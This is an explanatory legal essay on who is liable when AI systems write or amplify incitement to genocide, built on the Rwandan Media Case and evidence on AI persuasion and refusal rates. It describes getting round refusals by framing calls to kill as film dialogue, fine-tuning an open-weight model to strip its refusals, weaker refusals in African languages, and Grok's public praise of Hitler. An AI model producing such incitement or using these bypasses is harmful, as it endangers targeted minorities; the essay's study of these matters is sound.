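# Liability for incitement to mass violence when AI systems write or spread it

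## The trials, the law and the parties to an AI system

Incitement to genocide is the crime of directly and publicly calling on other people to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. It is an inchoate crime, meaning that a speaker can be guilty even if nobody acts on the call. International courts have convicted politicians, officials and media figures of it since 1998. In those cases, people composed the words and decided who would hear them. AI systems can now do both, because language models write text on request and ranking systems choose which posts reach which reader. When the text calls for killing, the company that trained the model, the company that runs the service, the platform that carries the output or the person who typed the request might be liable, or nobody might be. Much of the law for deciding who is liable grew out of cases about two newspapers and a radio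 station.

### Two newspapers and a radio station

Julius Streicher founded the German weekly *Der Stürmer* in 1923. It printed caricatures of Jews and tales of ritual murder, and by the late 1930s its articles were calling for the extermination of the Jews. In 1946 the Allied judges at Nuremberg convicted Streicher of crimes against humanity. They could not have convicted him of incitement to genocide, which was not yet a crime under international law (JusticeInfo, *The Appeal Chamber Shows the Deficiencies and the Weaknesses of the First*, 2007).

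The Rwandan cases came half a century later. Rwanda had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority, and from 1990 its government was at war with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up largely of Tutsi refugees. That year the journalist Hassan Ngeze founded *Kangura* ("Awaken"), a newspaper with Kinyarwanda and French versions. It was probably the best-known Rwandan newspaper of its time, according to the ICTR's *Trial Chamber Summary*. Its sixth issue, in December 1990, printed the "Ten Commandments", which called any Hutu who married a Tutsi woman or did business with Tutsi a traitor, and told Hutu to stop having mercy on Tutsi. From February 1991 each cover carried the line "The Voice that Awakens and Defends the Majority People", meaning the Hutu.

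Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a private station, went on air in July 1993. Its founders included Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian who had run the state information office, and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a lawyer and foreign-ministry official who had helped found the CDR, a Hutu extremist party. Radio mattered a great deal in Rwanda, where the ruling party had subsidised radio sets and given some away in the 1980s.

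Extracts from the trial judgment reproduced by the ICRC (the Red Cross committee in Geneva) give a fair idea of how the station's broadcasts changed. In December 1993 Barayagwiza talked on air about growing up Hutu, when his father did forced labour and his mother weeded fields belonging to Tutsi. The judges accepted this as an attempt to raise awareness of past discrimination. By March 1994 presenters were naming people. On 14 March the editor-in-chief read out a private letter from an RPF supporter, including the names of the man's children. An investigator later traced the man and learned that his whole family had died in the genocide.

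On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Over the next hundred days or so soldiers, militias and neighbours killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi; many estimates are far higher. RTLM's presenters now spoke openly of extermination, though partly in code words for its targets. *Inkotanyi* properly meant an RPF soldier and *Inyenzi* ("cockroach") an older Tutsi rebel group, but presenters often used both for Tutsi in general. On 4 June the presenter Kantano Habimana called for a hundred thousand young men to wipe out the Inkotanyi and told listeners to pick them out by height and looks: "Just look at his small nose and then break it." Kigali's prosecutor at the time, François Xavier Nsanzuwera, testified that he crossed at least four roadblocks on 10 April and found the men at each listening to RTLM.

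### The Media Case

The UN Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) in November 1994 and limited it to crimes committed that year. Prosecutors indicted Nahimana in July 1996, then Ngeze and Barayagwiza in October 1997, and the tribunal tried the three men together in what lawyers call the Media Case.

Barayagwiza almost avoided trial. Police in Cameroon arrested him in 1996, and he spent more than a year and a half in custody there before his transfer to the tribunal. In November 1999 the tribunal's appeals judges ordered his release because his detention had been illegal. Rwanda threatened to stop cooperating, and in March 2000 the judges reversed their order and instead granted him a lower sentence if he was convicted. He then boycotted the trial, saying that the Rwandan government was manipulating the tribunal, according to JusticeInfo's *Court of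 Appeals to Render Decision on Media Affair Wednesday* (2007). In the ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007), the appeals judges conceded that Rwandan officials' statements could count as an attempt at pressure, but found no proof that the pressure had worked.

On 3 December 2003 the trial judges found all three men guilty of genocide, conspiracy to commit genocide, incitement, and the crimes against humanity of extermination and persecution. Nahimana and Ngeze received life sentences. Barayagwiza's sentence, after the reduction he was owed, was 35 years.

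The appeals judges overturned much of this on 28 November 2007. They reversed the conspiracy convictions of all three defendants because the evidence fitted a common plan but also other explanations. They also held that every conviction had to rest on conduct in 1994. Earlier issues of *Kangura* and earlier broadcasts could be used only to help explain what the 1994 material meant.

They then had to match what remained to one of two forms of responsibility in the tribunal's statute. Article 6(1) covers a person who plans, instigates, orders, commits or aids a crime. Instigation here means prompting another person to commit a crime that is then committed, so unlike incitement, it requires a causal contribution. Article 6(3) covers superior responsibility, which makes a person with effective control over others liable for failing to prevent or punish their crimes. Effective control is the material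 ability to prevent or punish the crimes, whatever the person's formal title. The orders at the end of the ICTR's *Judgement* (2007) left the following convictions in place.

| | Convictions left after the appeal | Form of responsibility | Sentence at trial | Final sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahimana | Incitement; persecution (both only for RTLM broadcasts after 6 April 1994) | Superior, Article 6(3) | Life | 30 years |
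| Barayagwiza | Genocide; extermination; persecution (all through CDR members and their militia) | Instigating, and for extermination also ordering and planning, Article 6(1) | 35 years | 32 years |
| Ngeze | Incitement (articles in *Kangura* in 1994); genocide and extermination (acts in Gisenyi prefecture) | Article 6(1); aiding and abetting for genocide and extermination | Life | 35 years |

Barayagwiza had been the number two at RTLM, yet no conviction for any broadcast survived. The judges were sure that he had controlled the station in the months before its broadcasts became criminal, but not afterwards. He went to prison for what he did at roadblocks. Nahimana, by contrast, was held liable for the broadcasts after 6 April 1994 as the superior of the people who made them, although nobody showed that he had played an active part in them. Only Ngeze kept an incitement conviction as a publisher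 in the ordinary sense, for three articles in *Kangura*, two of which he had written. *Kangura* did not appear between 6 April and 17 July, and the appeals judges did not accept that its articles had contributed substantially to the killings. They upheld the conviction because incitement requires no such contribution.

Four of the five judges wrote partial dissents, and Judge Theodor Meron thought the errors at trial were serious enough to send the case back. The sentences changed less than the verdicts, and JusticeInfo reported that this surprised more than one lawyer.

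Barayagwiza died in April 2010 while serving his sentence (ICTR, 2012). Nahimana won early release in 2016. Ngeze was still in prison in Benin in September 2026. That month his lawyer, Pettay (2026), asked the successor court in *Request to Consider Additional Document* to consider a declaration in which Ngeze accepts personal responsibility "fully and without reservation" (translated from the French).

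### The treaty texts

The crime comes from the Genocide Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948. Article III lists the punishable acts, and item (c) reads, in full, "Direct and public incitement to commit genocide". The ICTR's statute repeats those words. Genocide requires the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such, and the ICTR's judges required the same intent of the person who incites it. Article IV makes rulers, public officials and private individuals punishable, so a newspaper owner with no public office can be punished.

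The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the permanent International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, imposes criminal responsibility under Article 25(3)(e) on anyone who "directly and publicly incites others to commit genocide". The wording is almost the same as in the Genocide Convention, but the Convention lists incitement as a punishable act alongside genocide itself, while the Rome Statute lists it among the ways a person can take part in a crime. Lawyers still disagree about whether the move had any legal effect.

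Neither text has an equivalent for other mass crimes. Under the Rome Statute, a person who urges others to commit war crimes or crimes against humanity is liable only if someone then carries out or attempts the crime. So a broadcast that calls for driving a minority out of a province, without calling for its destruction, is not a crime under the Statute unless someone acts on it. National laws often go further and punish incitement to violence or hatred as separate offences with their own tests. Hate speech, which attacks or demeans a group without necessarily calling for violence against it, is lawful in some countries and criminal in others.

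### Four kinds of responsibility

The Media Case concerned only the individual criminal liability of three men, who faced prison if convicted. This kind of liability carries the heaviest burden of proof, because the prosecution must prove each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. The ICC can try only human beings, so an AI company cannot be a defendant there, although its managers and engineers can if the court has jurisdiction over the events. Some national systems allow prosecutors to charge a company.

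States answer to a different court, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), also in The Hague, which hears disputes between governments and does not send anyone to prison. In January 2026 it heard The Gambia's case over the killing of Rohingya in 2016 and 2017. IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026) explains that the case was about whether Myanmar failed in its duties to prevent and punish genocide, not whether individual officers were guilty. The standard of proof is still high. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's case against Serbia, the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence that a state had committed genocide, and a high level of certainty that it had failed to prevent one. A government could bear this kind of responsibility if a state broadcaster ran an inciting chatbot. It could also be responsible for a private broadcaster's chatbot if it directed the broadcaster, or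 had a duty to stop it and did nothing.

Victims can themselves bring a civil claim for damages against a person or a company, usually by arguing that the defendant was negligent or sold a defective product. In common-law countries they need to show only that their account is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than in a criminal trial. Many other legal systems require the judge to be more firmly convinced. A claim can also fail before anyone weighs the evidence. In the United States the usual obstacle is Section 230, the statute that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of what others post.

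A public authority can enforce regulatory duties whether or not anyone has come to harm. A legislature requires a class of companies to assess risks, remove certain content or keep records, and the authority can fine a company that fails to do so. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their own systems create, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The standard of proof depends on the statute and on how closely courts review the regulator. The regulator has to prove only that the company skipped a step the law required, not that it wanted or caused a massacre.

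All four can apply to the same events, but a finding under one does not settle the others. For example, a regulatory fine does not establish that a company incited violence.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token that might come next. After "The capital of Rwanda is" it might give "Kigali" 97 per cent and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. The software then picks one token, usually by a lottery weighted with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds of this. The probability of a whole text of *n* tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

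P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In training, the developer first adjusts the model's parameters on an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next token well. A second round of training makes some kinds of answer more likely than others. The model learns to refuse in this round, because the developer rewards outputs that decline, for example, a request for a call to violence. This makes the forbidden text less likely but does not remove the model's ability to produce it, and an unusually worded request can make it more likely again.

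AI-written text is awkward for the law because no person chooses its sentences. The same request can produce a different text each time, and no employee of the developer has read the text before it appears on the user's screen. The text depends on the training data, the rewards, the standing instructions and the request, which are chosen by different people.

### Who stands in the chain

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. It knows the most about what the model can produce but often knows nothing about a particular conversation. The deployer builds the model into a service and runs it. It writes the standing instructions that precede every conversation, which users normally do not see, and can keep logs and add filters that block certain outputs. The user gives the system its instructions or publishes what it produces. A platform hosts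 what others post and uses a ranking system to decide who sees it. The ranking system predicts how people will react to each post, from clicks, comments, shares and viewing time, and orders their feeds accordingly, but does not write anything itself.

One company can hold several of these positions at once. The big AI companies train models and run chatbots on them, so they are both developers and deployers. A social network that offers its own chatbot is also a platform.

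The chain changes when the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can run or alter the model outside the developer's control. A deployer can then train the model further on texts it chooses, and a fairly small amount of this training can remove the model's refusals. The developer cannot see this happening and cannot turn off the altered copy.

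The chain of people behind *Kangura* was very short, because Ngeze founded the paper, edited it and wrote for it. RTLM's chain was longer, because presenters spoke and others managed the station, but it ended with a human speaker whom a court could identify and, in principle, try.

### Three scenarios

The following cases are invented, and each breaks the chain at a different point. In all of them, the target is an ethnic minority that the Genocide Convention protects, and killings follow. Only some of the killers had seen the messages.

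In scenario A, a militia leader wants the minority destroyed and subscribes to a commercial chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot also trained the model. Its terms forbid calls to violence, and the model usually refuses to write them, but the leader gets around this by presenting the messages as film dialogue. He supplies a list of several thousand men in his region, with their villages, trades, family losses and debts. The chatbot writes each man a message that blames the minority for his particular troubles and tells him to kill his neighbours. The leader sends each message privately, to one recipient. Nobody at the company knows about him, but the staff know that users sometimes get past the refusals.

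In Scenario B, a partisan broadcaster downloads an open-weight model. Its technicians train the model further on the station's archive of hostile programmes, remove its refusals and offer it to the audience as a chat service under the station's name. Listeners ask about the news, the war and prices at the market. In some of these conversations, the service urges them to attack the minority and suggests where to find its members. No one at the broadcaster scripted those answers or read them in advance, but the managers can read the logs and could shut the service down within minutes. The original developer, in another country, published the model under a licence that prohibits such use and has had no contact with the station. The scenario roughly matches RTLM in its owners and audience, but there is no equivalent of the presenter Kantano Habimana to put on trial.

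In scenario C, people write all the words. Supporters of an armed movement post calls to kill the minority on a large social platform, at first to small followings. The platform's ranking system correctly predicts that these posts will draw far more comments and shares than ordinary ones, and it places them in the feeds of millions of people who don't follow those accounts. The engineers built the system to keep people on the platform. No employee wants violence, but the company earns advertising revenue from the attention, and its staff can change the ranking at any time.

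## What AI changes in the production and targeting of inflammatory content

RTLM needed a transmitter and presenters who spoke Kinyarwanda, and everyone who tuned in heard the same programme. A person with a phone can now use AI to make a realistic picture or a page of argument in seconds, in dozens of languages, and ask for a different version for each reader. Some AI output also reaches the public before any person has read it. How much this adds to the danger of mass violence is harder to establish, because most of the good evidence is about hateful pictures or political opinions rather than calls to kill.

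### Muslims in India, Rohingya in Southeast Asia

*AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) documents 1,326 AI-generated images and videos attacking Muslims. Researchers chose 297 public accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram that regularly posted hateful material in Hindi or English, and checked their posts from May 2023 to May 2025 by hand. Few of the images and videos dated from before mid-2024. The researchers attribute the later rise to image tools becoming better and easier to get, and think OpenAI probably sped it up by building its image generator into ChatGPT.

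The study reports a reach of 27.3 million "engagements", but 24.5 million of those were views. The other 2.8 million or so were likes, comments and shares, two-thirds of them on Instagram. The platforms received reports about 187 of the posts and had removed one when the researchers wrote up their results.

The researchers picked accounts already known for hate, so the count does not measure how common such images are on Indian social media as a whole. Much of the material is hate speech rather than incitement. It includes snakes wearing skullcaps, invented Muslim plots against the railways and sexualised pictures of Muslim women. One category does cover images that suggested or encouraged violence. People made all of these things before AI, but Zenith Khan, a co-author of the study, told Al Jazeera that anyone could now make the sexualised pictures "at speed and at no cost".

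In October 2026 attackers threw Molotov cocktails at a Rohingya settlement in the Malaysian state of Johor. According to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026), bots and fake accounts had been pushing AI-generated videos for months, and two clips had just gone viral on Facebook. They appeared to show young Rohingya calling Malays cowards and challenging them to a street fight. One of the men in them says that somebody misused his photograph. The police believe the clips triggered the attack. That is not a court finding, but it is a more direct link to an attack than anyone has shown for the Indian images. As described, the clips showed an apparent provocation by Rohingya and did not tell anyone to attack them.

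In December 2023, hundreds of young people stormed a shelter in Banda Aceh, Indonesia, forced 137 Rohingya refugees onto trucks and demanded their deportation. The UN refugee agency blamed a coordinated online campaign. New Mandala reports that the campaign included AI-generated images spread by bot accounts.

Evidence from current wars is more limited. In August 2026, during fighting in Myanmar's Rakhine State, a Facebook page posted a fabricated video that portrayed the Rohingya as part of a foreign plot to seize the region. The Burma Human Rights Network documents posts of this kind every month. But a fabricated video is not necessarily made with AI, and propagandists can invent such plots without it.

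### Advertisements that should not have passed

Campaigners have also tested whether platforms would accept such material as paid advertising. *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (Sabrang India, 2024) reports that the campaign group Ekō and a partner organisation submitted 22 advertisements to Meta during India's 2024 election, each with an AI-generated image. Some called for the killing of Muslims, and one for the execution of an opposition leader. The investigation found that Meta approved 14 of them within 24 hours, and that all 14 broke Meta's own rules.

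Ekō repeated the exercise in Germany in February 2025 with ten advertisements, including calls to gas immigrants and AI-generated pictures of burning mosques and synagogues. X approved all ten and Meta approved five, according to Kowatek's *Meta, X approved ads containing violent anti-Muslim, antisemitic hate speech*. Ekō then withdrew the advertisements.

Similar tests had produced the same results before anyone tried AI-generated images. The Intercept (2023) reported that the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh had got violent advertisements past Facebook's review, and that an earlier set inciting violence against the Rohingya had all passed too. The weak point was the platform's review, though AI did save the testers the cost of an illustrator, as it would for a real propagandist.

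### Grok in July 2025

In the cases so far, a person asked for the picture and decided to post it. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, instead replies to posts on X automatically and in public. On 8 July 2025 it began praising Adolf Hitler. PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) quotes a reply that Hitler would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively". In other replies, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and temporarily limited the bot to answering with images.

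Days earlier the company had changed the standing instructions it publishes for Grok to say that the bot should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). In its apology, xAI attributed the fault to an update late on 7 July that had added outdated instructions by mistake (quoted in The Post Millennial). These made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (quoted in Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The update was active for 16 hours, and xAI described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in KOST 103.5, 2025, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*).

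Musk seemed to disagree with xAI's statement. According to Maginative, he wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he is right, the people who trained the model were at least partly at fault, whereas xAI's statement implies that the fault lay with the people who ran the service. Both groups worked for the same company, so nobody had to settle the question. In scenario B, the trainers and operators are strangers in different countries, so a court would have to decide where the fault lay.

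In an earlier incident, in May 2025, Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites this episode to introduce its research on whether a company could quietly use a chatbot to change what its users believe.

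### How far AI-written messages shift opinion

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate their agreement with a political statement, chat for a few minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. The researchers compare their ratings with those of people who chatted about something else.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far 19 models could shift the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The most persuasive model moved opinion by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, and at least a third of the effect of one model's conversations remained a month later. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive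 also made them less accurate. Training a small open-weight model to choose persuasive replies raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial model, so the broadcaster in scenario B would not need an expensive system.

Tailoring did much less than many people feared. Giving the model a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions age, gender and party as well, added only 0.43 points on average. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which neither customised messages nor long conversations beat a single basic argument. Tailoring therefore added little in both studies, although their results on conversation differ. On this evidence, the militia leader in scenario A would gain little from his list of debts and family losses. That may not hold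 in a war, because the experiments used people's opinions and demographic details to argue about British policy and did not test using a brother's death to argue for revenge.

AI models are also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18,978 conversations, found that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win cash prizes. The advantage seems to come from writing more text, faster. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching.

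All of these participants had agreed to talk as part of a study. Velez and colleagues examined what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 Americans an AI assistant and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, another group had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical referendum, the open conversation would have shifted 21 per cent of votes and the eight weeks of covert persuasion about 1 per cent, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

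One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. Getting people's attention also adds to the cost of persuading them. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate of $48 to $75 for each voter a chatbot persuades, against $100 by traditional methods, but the traditional methods still reach large numbers more easily. The broadcaster in scenario B already has an audience, as RTLM did before it began calling for killing, and its listeners ask about the war without prompting. The small effect in the American study may therefore be a poor guide to what the broadcaster's chatbot could do.

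The topics in these experiments are mild. Conspiracy theories are closer to the stories that precede massacres. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could promote such beliefs as well as weaken them. Correcting the participants afterwards reversed the effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to take part.

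### Opinion is not violence

A person who moves ten points towards a hostile opinion has not taken a step towards attacking anyone. Even for peaceful acts, changing someone's mind and getting them to act seem to be separate. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, with their own names and email addresses, after a chat with a model. The chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the chat that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

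That last result is probably the most relevant to incitement. The men Nsanzuwera found listening to RTLM were already at the Kigali roadblocks. If AI messages work mainly by getting sympathisers to act, studies of average opinion miss the group that matters most. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no danger, and nobody knows whether the result extends to dangerous acts.

None of these experiments measured violence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It includes an experiment with 1,042 Americans in the days after the political activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025. A model argued against the conspiracy theories that participants held about the killing, and the experiment also measured their support for political violence. The chat had no effect on that support,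 perhaps because it was already near the bottom of the scale in every group. The study measured an attitude rather than an act, and the model was meant to calm people down. It would be unethical to expose people to real calls to kill and count the attacks that followed, so this gap is likely to remain.

### How often models refuse

These changes matter less if the models refuse to write the material. The big developers publish refusal figures, but none of those below is specific to requests for calls to violence against an ethnic group.

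Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, reports tests of plainly harmful requests across 16 subject areas and seven languages. The model gave a harmless answer 94.67 per cent of the time without any standing instructions from a deployer, and 99.53 per cent of the time on Anthropic's own chat site, where the company adds safety instructions. The grading was strict, and neither test included the extra monitoring that Anthropic applies in practice. Even so, the model was roughly eleven times as likely to give some harmful help without the deployer's instructions, which is a reason not to treat the deployer as a mere conduit. In longer conversations, the model without instructions did worse on violent extremism than its predecessor.

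OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations, chosen because its existing models had handled them badly. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided forbidden output in 90.6 per cent of the extremism cases and 98.2 per cent of the hate cases. Because of this selection, OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as safer on challenging requests.

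Outside tests have been less favourable. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published an index based on more than 25,000 chats with six leading models, and found gaps in the ability of all six to detect and counter antisemitism (*Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism*, 2026). Some wrote harmful content in answer to "relatively straightforward prompts", including a video script that blamed economic collapses on Jewish bankers, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. Image models may be more permissive still. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), five of them produced 94 to 98 per cent of the hateful picture stories that the researchers requested.

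Refusal rates also vary between languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six older models with harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini refused 47 per cent of the requests in English and 1 per cent in Yoruba, and three other models refused none in Yoruba. *LSR* (2026) found a similar gap in the somewhat newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90 per cent of harmful requests in English, 40 per cent in Hausa and 35 per cent in Igala, a Nigerian language with some two million speakers. That test used only 14 requests per language, so a single answer changes the rate by seven percentage points, but the direction is the same as in the first study. Newer models may do better, but Anthropic's seven languages do not include Kinyarwanda or Burmese, so its figures are weak evidence about the languages used to incite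 the Rwandan and Rohingya killings.

How often models refuse also depends on the target. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which also used older models, refusal rates for content about religious groups were highest when the target was Jews or Muslims and lowest when it was Taoists. A minority little known outside its own country might get less protection than Jews or Muslims, although the study did not test that.

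These percentages are almost irrelevant to scenario B, because they describe the original model and the audience used only the altered one.

### Where this meets the law

AI's low cost, speed and wide choice of languages mainly increase the volume of inflammatory content. They let far more people run a newspaper like *Kangura*, but incitement does not depend on the number of copies, and three articles were enough to convict its editor, Ngeze. Courts have also dealt with hateful pictures before, since *Der Stürmer* was full of caricatures. The Johor clips are harder to treat as incitement, because incitement has to be direct and a faked insult attributed to the victims contains no call to act.

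Tailoring seems to add little persuasive force, but it may matter greatly in law, because incitement must be public and each message in scenario A goes to one man. The persuasion experiments are relevant to the causal link that instigation requires, but an average shift of a few points would not show that a particular message led a particular person to kill. Refusal tests can help show what a company knew. A developer that has published its own failure rate can hardly deny knowing that some harmful requests succeed, but that general knowledge is very different from knowing about the militia leader.

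AI can produce text that no person wrote or read. This is the hardest change for the law, because judges have always looked for genocidal intent in a speaker or writer. No one has shown that anyone at xAI chose the word "MechaHitler". If the chatbot in scenario B tells a listener where to find the minority, a prosecutor will have to look for intent in the archive the technicians selected, the refusals they removed and the managers' decision to leave the service running.

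## Direct and public: what counts as incitement

To convict someone of incitement to genocide, judges must find that the person directly and publicly called on others to commit genocide, and did so with genocidal intent. In the Media Case, the appeals judges held that the crime is complete as soon as the words are spoken or published, however long their effects last. A 1993 broadcast therefore fell outside the period the Rwanda tribunal could judge, even if listeners went on to kill in 1994. By the same reasoning, each new answer from a chatbot would count as a new publication.

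The call must be for genocide as the Convention defines it. The acts it lists are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births and taking away its children. A politician who demands that a minority lose its shops or citizenship, or even leave the country, has not usually called for any of these acts.

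Hate speech and instigation can use much the same words as incitement, but the legal requirements differ.

| | Does it need a call to commit a crime? | Does it have to be public? | Does someone have to commit the crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | No | Depends on national law | No |
| Incitement | Yes, a direct call to commit genocide | Yes | No |
| Instigation | Yes, but an implied prompt can be enough | No | Yes, and the prompting must have contributed to it |

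A man who whispers to his cousin that it is time to kill the neighbours can be guilty of instigation if the cousin kills them, but he is not guilty of incitement, because incitement must be public and nobody else could hear him.

### What the audience understood

The leading case on the word "direct" concerns Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of Taba, a commune in central Rwanda. Early on 19 April 1994, he joined a crowd of more than a hundred people gathered around the body of a young militiaman. He urged them to unite against what he called the sole enemy, the accomplices of the *Inkotanyi*. Literally, the phrase meant people who helped a rebel army.

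The Rwanda tribunal convicted Akayesu in September 1998, in the first genocide judgment by an international court after a trial. The judges had heard from witnesses in the crowd and from a linguist, Mathias Ruzindana, who testified about how Rwandans used *Inkotanyi* and similar words in 1994. They found that the crowd understood the speech as a call to kill Tutsi, and that Akayesu knew it would.

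The judges defined direct incitement as more than a vague or indirect suggestion. But a speech that is direct in one country may not be direct in another, so they looked mainly at whether the intended audience "immediately grasped the implication". A court that follows them has to identify that audience and work out what the words meant to those people at the time. Evidence can come from linguists, listeners and the speaker's use of the same words on other occasions. The Media Case appeals judges added that a court cannot convict if the words are still ambiguous after it has considered the context, although it does not matter if they would puzzle an outsider.

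This approach deals with euphemism fairly well. Georges Ruggiu, a Belgian who broadcast in French on RTLM, pleaded guilty to incitement in 2000 and received 12 years. He had told listeners to "go to work", a literal translation of a Rwandan expression. In his plea he accepted that this had come to mean killing Tutsi and Hutu opponents of the government, and that *Inyenzi* ("cockroach") had come to mean people who were to be killed. The court had an unusual advantage because the speaker himself explained what the words meant.

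Without a confession, judges can disagree sharply about the same speech. In November 1992 Léon Mugesera, a politician in Rwanda's ruling party, spoke to about a thousand people at Kabaya, in the north-west. He said he had told an opponent that the man's home was in Ethiopia, and that "we" would quickly send him back there by the Nyabarongo river. Hutu propagandists had long claimed that the Tutsi came from Ethiopia. No boat could make that journey, and killers had thrown Tutsi bodies into rivers in earlier massacres. Mugesera also warned his listeners that anyone whose throat they did not cut would cut theirs.

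Mugesera settled in Canada, and the government tried to deport him for the speech. In 2003 the Federal Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, reading the speech largely as fierce but legitimate politics about elections and self-defence. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that ruling in June 2005. It held that Mugesera had incited murder, genocide and hatred, because people who knew the history would have understood the reference to the river as a threat to kill. Because this was a deportation case, the government faced a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial. Canada deported Mugesera in 2012, and a Rwandan court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2016.

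One objection to the Akayesu test is that it makes a speaker's liability depend on how listeners understood him. Someone who killed has a reason to testify that he was only doing what he was told, and a linguist who testifies after a genocide may be influenced by knowing that it happened. The separate requirement of genocidal intent protects a speaker whose audience heard something he did not mean, but this protection is limited because judges often infer the intent from the same words.

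Under this test, an AI-written message can be direct even if nothing in it would alarm a foreign engineer. A model trained on RTLM transcripts would learn to use *Inyenzi* as the presenters did, and a filter that searches for "kill" would let "go to work" through. Whether the engineer knew what such an expression meant matters to the engineer's intent, but it doesn't change how Rwandan readers would have understood it.

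### Where hate speech stops and incitement begins

The appeals judges in the Media Case distinguished hate speech from incitement to genocide more firmly than the trial judges had. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal campaign group, had warned them in a written submission against blurring the two. The appeals judges agreed, holding that hate speech often comes before or alongside a call to genocide, but only the direct call is punishable as incitement.

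From the remaining evidence, they found that RTLM's broadcasts between 1 January and 6 April 1994 had stirred up ethnic hatred, but that the prosecution had not shown that any of them directly called for genocide. Those broadcasts included weeks of programmes in which presenters named individual people as enemies. They found that some broadcasts after 6 April did directly call for genocide. On 13 May, for example, Kantano Habimana, the presenter who later told listeners to look for small noses, spoke of exterminating the Tutsi "from the surface of the earth".

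The three articles in *Kangura* that passed the test all appeared in the first weeks of 1994. One, "The Last Lie", warned that if the *Inyenzi* attacked again, neither they nor any accomplice would be left in Rwanda. Another was titled "Who Will Survive the War of March?" and the third asked how the UN's troops would perish. The threat of extermination in "The Last Lie" was conditional on another rebel attack. The judges still treated it as a direct call, presumably because the threat covered Tutsi civilians who had no say in what the rebels did.

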